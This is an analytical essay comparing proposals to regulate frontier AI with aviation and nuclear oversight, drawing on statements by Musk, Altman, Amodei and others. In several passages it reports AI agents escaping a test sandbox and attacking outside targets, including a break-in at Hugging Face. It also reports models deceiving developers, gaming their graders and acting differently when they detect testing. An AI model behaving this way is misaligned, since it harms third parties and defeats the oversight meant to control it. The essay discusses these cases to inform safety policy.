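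Musk answered that an agency should begin by gaining "insight into the status of AI activity" and write rules once it understood the situation. This proposal is sensible, but much more modest than his posts suggest. An agency that only collected information could not stop a release, whereas the FAA can keep an aircraft out of service. Musk had also given the governors a good reason to go slowly. Earlier in the talk, he said that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody repeals them. His example was an early motoring rule in many states that required a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of the car. Legislators wrote that rule because cars looked frightening and nobody yet knew how they would cause harm. Musk wanted governments to act on AI from roughly the same position.

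### Whether companies would leave, and who can build AI

Musk expected AI companies to complain that rules would stifle innovation and drive the industry to China. He pointed out that neither Boeing nor the carmakers had moved there. He said companies do not leave over regulation "unless it's really overbearing", and he was not proposing rules like that.

The Boeing example supports a narrower claim than Musk drew from it. Leaving the United States would not free Boeing from the FAA, because an airliner built abroad still needs American approval before American airlines can fly it. A government could likewise regulate the sale or use of an AI model on its territory, wherever the company trained it. That would protect the country from unsafe products, but it would not stop a laboratory elsewhere from losing control of a system, and the harm could cross borders even if nothing was sold. The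 example also offers little evidence about foreign companies that were never in the United States.

In August 2017 a Twitter user asked how a government could regulate something that a lone hacker might do in a basement. Musk replied that advanced AI was "far too complex for that" and needed a team of the world's best researchers "with massive computing resources", according to CleanTechnica's *Artificial Intelligence More Dangerous Than North Korea, Elon Musk Tweets*. If he is right, a government would have a few large, visible companies to watch, as it does with airliners.

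Later proposals rely heavily on this reply, because they use computing power to decide which companies to regulate. But the reply only covers building a model from scratch. Once a model exists, a thief can copy the file, and anyone can copy it if the developer has published it. Amodei warned the Senate about both possibilities. The computing power needed for a given level of ability has also tended to fall as methods improve, so a threshold set today may be too high to cover dangerous models built later.

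### Altman's licences and Amodei's tests

Altman supported a licensing agency for AI at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for this, and agreed that the agency should be able to take the licence away.

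When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed these:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence.
- A set of safety standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
- Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

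Altman wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, not for the models of 2023. He also wanted to leave small companies, researchers and open-source projects alone. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a license, though he preferred one based on what a model could do. When pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He also wanted international standards, since an American agency could not control the rest of the world, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

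This proposal is closer to the way the government regulates nuclear reactors, though people often group it with the comparison to aircraft. The licence covers the company's activity, so an agency could in principle step in before a model was finished. Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of the AI companies, testified in favour of something like drug approval. He would require developers to make a "safety case", a reasoned argument that outside scientists could check, and to explain why the benefits outweighed the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing ones to regulate the riskier uses of AI.

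In May 2025, Fortune (2025) called Altman's latest Senate testimony "worlds away" from his request for a licensing agency two years earlier.

Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 and directly compared AI with cars and aircraft. Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that the AI models of the near future would be powerful and useful machines that "can be lethal if designed badly or misused". He recommended a "testing and auditing regime" in which every new model would have to pass safety tests during development and again before release. Tests of whether a model could help someone carry out biological, cyber or radiological attacks would come first, because he judged those dangers severe and close. Other tests could cover bias, privacy or a system's ability to escape human control.

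Amodei had some evidence for the biological danger. Some steps in making a biological weapon could not be found on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply them. The models of the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that within two or three years, models might supply all of them unless companies added safeguards.

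Amodei's 2023 plan was stricter than aircraft certification in one respect, since it included tests at regular checkpoints while the company was still training the model. He accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He was more cautious about whether the tests would work. He wrote that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and that it was hard to learn all the ways a model might misbehave without releasing it widely. This is a problem for a plan that calls for tests before release. He wanted the government to pay for better methods and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the overseer, although the institute specializes in measurement and has no experience of keeping products off the market.

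### Amodei's plan of June 2026

For the next few years Amodei asked for much less than this. He and Anthropic supported laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that if a company fixes its requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, and some of the biggest risks may be left out.

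Amodei accepted much of Governor Ducey's argument. He thought disclosure should come first and binding rules later, once legislators had evidence of what to target. He thought that time had come because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. His timing falls between Musk's two options, because governments would act after seeing evidence of danger but before a catastrophe.

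Amodei wrote that the best analogy for AI was "to cars, airplanes, or drugs", which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if somebody designs or operates them badly. From these he chose aviation, and proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. His plan has five main elements:

- **Scope:** The rules apply to models above a threshold of computing power.
- **Testing:** A qualified third party must test them for four risks, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects.
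- **Power to block:** The government can block or deter the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks in those areas, with protection against political favouritism.
- **Security:** Companies must guard their model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and pay people to try to break in.
- **Incident reports:** Companies must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

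The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this power to block a release with the plan OpenAI had proposed eight days earlier, under which an outside evaluator examines the model but cannot stop the company from releasing it.

Amodei supports existing regulators only up to a point. Later in the same essay he complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he urges the FDA and its European counterpart to accept AI simulations in place of some animal and human studies. He fears overregulation more than underregulation for the medicines that AI helps to invent, and has the opposite fear about AI itself. These views are consistent, because a dangerous model could harm people who never used it, whereas a bad drug harms the people who take it. But his complaint shows that he does not want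 AI regulated exactly as drugs are, and a model would be obsolete long before a seven-year review ended.

Amodei also thought the comparison with aircraft might soon stop fitting. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and threaten humanity as well as public safety. Governments might then need harsher measures than an FAA for AI, and by the autumn he was asking for some. His June position resolved the tension in Musk's argument because he treated aircraft as the right model for now, to be replaced by something stricter if AI began to threaten everybody. The risk is that governments may not recognize the change in time.

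### One model and one aircraft

Anthropic (2026) published the details of the plan as its Advanced AI Framework. The framework applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Take an imaginary model called Heron, with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

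6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

Heron is therefore six times over the computing threshold. If its developer earns $2 billion a year from AI, the rules apply. A startup that trained an identical model while earning $100 million and spending $900 million would be exempt, however dangerous the model. Aviation law doesn't exempt an airliner because its manufacturer is small. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less computing power in future and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

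The table follows Heron through the framework next to a new airliner.

| Stage | The airliner | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | The manufacturer applies to the FAA, and together they settle which rules the design must meet | The developer publishes its own safety framework and needs no permission to train |
| Choosing the tests | The FAA sets the criteria for acceptance before the results come in | The developer chooses its tests and describes them in its safety framework |
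| Testing | The manufacturer runs ground and flight tests, and the FAA oversees the official ones | The developer tests for the four risks, and an independent evaluator gives its own assessment |
| Entering service | The FAA must first issue a type certificate | The developer publishes a system card, a summary of test results and risks, and releases the model |
| Making copies | The FAA approves the factory and each aircraft | No step, because the copies are identical |
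| Preventing theft | Certification does not require the manufacturer to guard the design | The developer must protect the weights against outsiders and its own staff |
| In service | The FAA can order repairs or ground the type | The developer publishes a risk report every six months; the agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on access |
| After an accident | The NTSB investigates independently | The developer reports a critical incident to the agency within 15 days |

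The biggest difference is at release. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA finds that it meets the standards, whereas Heron's developer can release it unless somebody stops them. The evaluator has to review the developer's latest risk report, but the framework does not require it to examine a new model before public release. If Heron came out a week after one report, the next might not be due for almost six months, and the developer's own system card would be the main safety document until then. In his essay, Amodei wants tests that can block a release, so his summary sounds closer to the FAA's approach than the framework does.

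Suppose the evaluator then finds that users can easily get around Heron's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. A finding of significant catastrophic risk counts as a violation, and the agency may seek a remedy. In an extreme case, it could make the developer restrict access to a model already in use. The other violations concern missing documents and evaluators who were unqualified or biased, or who had too little time or access.

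Suppose instead that the evaluator is satisfied but the agency's own scientists are not. Under one safeguard that Anthropic offers legislators, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Under another, it would have to go to court for any remedy, though judges could allow temporary measures when a catastrophe was imminent. These options protect companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated agency, which is reasonable. But they reverse the burden of proof used for aircraft, where the manufacturer has to satisfy the government. The government would have to rely on somebody else's finding and perhaps persuade a judge.

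Anthropic's plan has stricter rules on evaluators' independence than the FAA's system, at least on paper. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees make findings on the agency's behalf. Anthropic would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and leave the others mostly free to publish their concerns. The developer would still hire the evaluator, so it might look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random, and that a common fund could pay them.

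Some of the risks on Anthropic's list have no equivalent in aviation, such as a model helping to design its successor or trying to escape its developer's control. A prototype aircraft on the ground endangers few people, but Heron might be writing code and running experiments inside the company for months before its release. Anthropic would require developers to cover such internal use in their risk reports when the model is substantially riskier than the ones they sell. It has dropped the compulsory checkpoints during training that Amodei wanted in 2023. This omission matters most for loss of control, which may begin before anyone has a chance to block the model's release.

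### Learning from accidents

Altman discussed the last row of the table at the conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, where he said that the world was right to be afraid. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) quotes him as saying that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and reports that he pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as models. On this account, aviation became safe because investigators studied each accident thoroughly and the industry used what they found. Altman wanted AI companies to learn as much as they could from every accident in the same way.

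Altman asked for a good culture of transparent reporting rather than regulation, according to 赵's Chinese account, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*. He credited federal oversight, along with accident reporting and accumulated experience, for making air travel safe, but he believed that AI companies could make their models safe without outside compulsion. He said they should be ready to slow down or even stop if they could not proceed safely. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) has the same emphasis.

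The NTSB, however, is a government body rather than a culture, and it is independent of both the manufacturer and the FAA. A company that investigates itself has reason to choose a flattering explanation and to keep the details from its competitors. Altman's idea would be much more useful with an independent investigator. This would also fill a gap in Anthropic's plan, which requires companies to report incidents but doesn't set up anyone to investigate them.

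The definition of a reportable incident would also matter. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen or sabotaged weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, which Altman called the company's worst accident, might not qualify. Nobody died, and by Altman's account the model escaped during a test and did not steal any weights. Yet an aviation investigator would hope to learn the most from this kind of near miss. Amodei's broader wording, which covers any safety incident in the four areas, would probably include it.

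The problem with Musk's comparison also applies to learning from accidents, which works very well when people survive to use the lessons. Altman warned that same autumn that people might lose control of the future and never get it back, and an investigation would then come too late to help. Investigating smaller, related accidents can make that outcome less likely, but somebody still has to prevent the first large one.

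### Bengio and Robinson

In October 2026, Bengio argued in the Financial Times that governments should approach AI like "other critical technologies including medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy" (Rao, 2026, *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*). Rao also reported that the White House showed little interest. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and unlike Altman and Amodei, he does not run a company that sells frontier models.

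David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI after three and a half years, was more concerned with how the laboratories operate. He wrote in The Atlantic about a series of incidents since early summer, including some in which AI agents escaped from controlled environments and attacked outside targets. He blamed a way of working that put speed and flexibility first, according to AFPBB News' *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026). He argued that frontier laboratories should instead adopt the careful planning and redundant safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, so that one unexpected human mistake could not lead to catastrophe.

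Redundancy means that a second safeguard still works when the first one fails. For an AI laboratory, this might mean a test environment with no internet connection, a separate monitor that watches for escape attempts by the model, and a person who can shut everything down. These precautions would apply while a company was training and testing a model, which is when the government has the smallest role under Anthropic's framework. An engineer can add a second safeguard without knowing exactly how the first will fail, but the two have to be independent enough that the same mistake does not defeat both.

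Robinson gave another reason for not relying on tests alone. He warned that AI models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested and might behave differently once they are in use. The FAA can assume that an airliner will fly the same way whether or not it is being tested.

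## The case for letting AI companies check one another

By the summer of 2026 Musk wanted the AI companies to police themselves, with the government as a last resort. In July he told The Economist that the leading companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and that each should give its rivals a week or two with a new model before releasing it. Under his proposal, the government would act only if somebody had flagged a security problem and the company was not working to fix it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

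Musk doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge, who "isn't driving the frontier of AI", could tell whether a model was fit for release. Engineers at a rival company could, and they would have a commercial reason to look hard for faults. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He also wanted the system to start immediately, because even six months is a long delay in this industry. Chief executives can call one another without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

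This is nearly the opposite of what Musk wanted in 2017, when he asked for a government agency. He also used to think competition pushed companies to neglect safety, but now he was relying on it to expose that neglect. Competition can do both, since a company may rush its own model and still want to find faults in a competitor's. But under the new plan the government waits for a complaint, and in 2017 Musk had warned that reacting to trouble would be too late.

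### What a rival would find, and what it would report

If Airbus inspected each new Boeing, its engineers would know where to look, but Airbus would gain from any delay and might exaggerate the problems they found. It might also go easy on Boeing, knowing that Boeing would inspect the next Airbus. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of cooperating in a similar way, by using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. The companies settled without admitting it.

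Defenders of Musk's plan have a fair answer to both worries. With several reviewers, one honest company is enough to expose a fault the others keep quiet about, and a reviewer who exaggerates can be asked to demonstrate the fault. Officials can also judge a demonstrated fault more easily than they can find one themselves, which partly answers the complaint that governments lack expertise. Musk and Altman, who have been fighting in court and online, seem unlikely to protect each other. Musk said they could "set aside our personal differences" if they had to talk.

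Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A company could let rivals question a model without sharing its weights or training methods. But the rivals would still learn what the model was good at and roughly when it would come out, and they could use its answers to train their own models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show one another unreleased models. Musk's company, xAI, is not a member. A neutral laboratory could protect the secrets better, but it would lack the competitor's motive that Musk was counting on.

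Each company would also have many models to check. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before the interview. If each released one a month, each would have 36 rival models a year to examine.

A review before release also does little to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed the week of Musk's interview. Musk's regular calls might have helped more, because a company that hears how a rival's sandbox failed can check its own.

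The other companies turned down Musk's idea of mutual checking, according to the German report *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting independent evaluators, rather than competitors, inside each company. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Altman agreed within hours and Musk backed the general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

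Microsoft moved further from Musk's position in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), which calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable when a model's capabilities are new. This is a good reply to Musk's point about expertise, because an official who could not build a frontier model may know far more about nerve agents than anybody at xAI.

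### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the signatories as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out four layers of controls and audits:

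1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and in use. Its controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
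4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their safety standards, which is similar to the calls Musk wanted. But none of the four layers gives a competitor access to a model, so they don't include the reviews he wanted.

The auditor has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak safeguard was working as designed. The nearest comparison is self-certification for cars, but without federal standards to certify against or an agency that can order a recall.

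Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Like Musk, he said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for misleading consumers. A company that broke its promises would face embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit if somebody was harmed, but no penalty under the accord.

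The text allows that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Duball writes that while OpenAI was promising to police itself, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had ignored employees' worries about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Employees had noticed a danger, as the first two layers are meant to ensure, but their warnings made too little difference. An outside auditor and a committee of directors might have done better, because the executives would have had to explain themselves to people who did not work for them. This oversight is the most useful part of the accord, provided the auditor is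 independent and the directors are willing to overrule a chief executive.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. The accord's defenders can point out that the realistic alternative that autumn was no action, because Congress was at an impasse. The Speaker of the House said that technological change had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete. The companies could start work on the four layers immediately and revise their standards at the next meeting.

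But the accord binds only the companies that signed it, and only as far as they choose to comply. No Chinese developer signed. A signatory that quietly skimped on its controls could release models sooner than those that kept their promises, which would put the careful companies at a disadvantage. Two months later, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". By early December, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had made another promise, agreeing to ten principles drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

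### "Go ahead"

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, thinks that companies wanting to slow down need nobody's permission. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the next day Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead. He wrote that they were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he said they should stop asking the government, in return, to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process that would replace product liability.

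He explained this in a Bloomberg interview reported in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). In his view, making a safe product is a company's basic duty, and the AI companies seemed to be bargaining over that duty. He accepted a few narrow rules, including transparency and audit standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent. He was also less worried than the people he was answering, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

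Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI would do so without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026), and Anthropic later delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Amodei, however, hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. A company that stopped for that long while its competitors carried on would probably lose its place at the frontier, and somebody else would build the dangerous model anyway. Sacks's advice works for short delays, but it doesn't solve the problem Musk described to the governors in 2017.

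His answer to the reckless competitor is product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, even without an official inspection. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will have to prove a defect but not carelessness. In the United States, OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball notes, however, that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, and Anthropic has warned investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Liability could deter a good deal of ordinary harm, but it works only if a victim can sue and the company can pay, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

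### Whether competition law lets companies slow down together

Sacks told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence and, in the same reply, accused them of wanting a cartel. Such an agreement might break competition law. Each company may decide on its own to slow down, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

American courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They would probably weigh a shared test for whether models help people make biological weapons in this second way. An agreement not to train a more capable model before next summer looks much more like a limit on output, and it may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering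 society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Amodei seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that some forms of coordination on pacing were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within eight days of his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. They still have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives who each say in public that slowing down would be wise may only share an opinion.

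Lawyers disagree about how large the obstacle is. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks contributors whether a joint slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge them, though a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing.

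Congress could remove some of the doubt. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. This would suit the calls Musk proposed, but agreeing to delay a model goes well beyond sharing a warning.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and favours structured safety talks instead. The suspicion is reasonable, since executives who may lawfully discuss when to release a model could easily move on to what to charge for it. A government lawyer in the room and a published record would make that harder, but the government would then be present from the first meeting. The companies can share information about accidents with little official help,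 whereas a binding agreement to slow down would probably need the government's approval before it began.

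## The case for limits stricter than those on aircraft

When Amodei proposed an aviation-style regulator in June 2026, he added that the most powerful AI systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need harsher rules. Biological threats, for example, could push governments that far, because someone attacking with a pathogen has a strong advantage over the defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. But he thought regulating dangers that had not yet emerged would be to "get ahead of ourselves." By September he wanted stricter measures, mostly because of what was happening inside the AI companies rather than because of biology.

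An agency that can only block releases has little say over models that companies train but don't release. Under rules like those for aircraft, a model that was never sold would not need a certificate. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

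### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI models were getting better at building their successors. He feared that this early form of recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

AI now does much of the work of developing AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. Code is easy to count, but much of research consists of deciding what to try, and the evidence on that is weaker. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a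 project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%, with five to seven days each. The gap is large, but the comparison covers only one problem and two people.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September that AI self-improvement was not about to cause an intelligence explosion (Naam, 2026, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, doubts that people worried about safety should be debating the question (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*).

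Amodei's other reason applies even without an explosion. During the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei thought an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this guess about the speed of progress. But the break-in happened during testing, so he did not have to assume that a model could escape before its release.

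### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks pacing would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He would spend an extra year or two on alignment, and he also wants the public to have time to decide how to use AI.

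The comparison with bacteria can also be used against Amodei. A superintelligence might differ from today's models as much as they differ from those of 2023, and lessons from systems that people can still catch cheating might not apply to one that can cheat undetected. Amodei can reply that deception and attacks on the software that grades a model already occur, so researchers can at least test remedies for them. That reply is good for the next generation or two of models but weaker for anything far beyond them.

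Some of Amodei's critics think he has badly underestimated the problem. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough. A slowdown of a year or two could be very valuable if Amodei is right about that, but it might only postpone the disaster if Lifland is right.

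### Inspectors inside the companies

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with the government's help where competition law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody could verify that those governments were complying.

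The inspectors come first because a promise to slow down is worth little unless somebody can check it. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, verify that it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at working power plants are an equally close comparison. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and by the end of November Amodei (2026) had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work had begun.

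An inspector of this kind could catch problems that a test before release would miss, such as a team switching off a monitor to meet a deadline. But METR cannot order Anthropic to stop. Access has not always been enough in banking either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them in time.

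### The five principles of November

Part 2, which appeared on 30 November, is Amodei's attempt to supply the missing force. He outlined a federal law with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test and audit the models.
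3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable and the agency followed a well-defined procedure. In June Amodei had asked only for the government to have power over deployment. The new power is much closer to nuclear licensing, because the agency could stop work on a model the company never meant to sell.

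Using the power would be hard. An aircraft inspector can compare a design with agreed criteria, but Lifland thinks contested judgment calls about AI are unavoidable while the science of assessing its risks is so immature. He supports the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own plans. He would prefer, though, to control the pace of AI by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can meter computing power without first deciding whether a model is safe, but a company that found more efficient methods could keep advancing under the cap.

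Amodei wants these rules in addition to product liability, which Sacks offered as the better alternative. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, complying with the new law would not protect a company from being sued, and states could mostly go further than the federal government.

### A waiting period before one model helps build the next

Under the speed limit in Amodei's plan, a company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He compared the limit to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

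A 60-day wait does not delay progress by 60 days, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the previous model lets a company's researchers work three times as fast as they could without AI, and that Heron, the imaginary model compared earlier with an airliner, would let them work four times as fast. During the wait they get through 180 days' worth of unaided work, which would have taken them 45 days with Heron. The wait has cost them 15 days:

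60 × (1 − 3/4) = 15

If Heron let them work six times as fast, the wait would set them back 30 days. So the wait sets a company back further when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when outsiders most need time to examine the new model. These delays add up over successive models.

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the total delay in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. Lifland gave the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

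| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research, Lifland | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work, Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and they support each other less than they seem to because they rely on the same forecasting model. Lifland also assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several modest ones. The estimates would have to be too low by a factor of three or more for a 60-day wait to provide even the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped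 for. Otherwise, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or most of the delay would have to come from the fifth principle.

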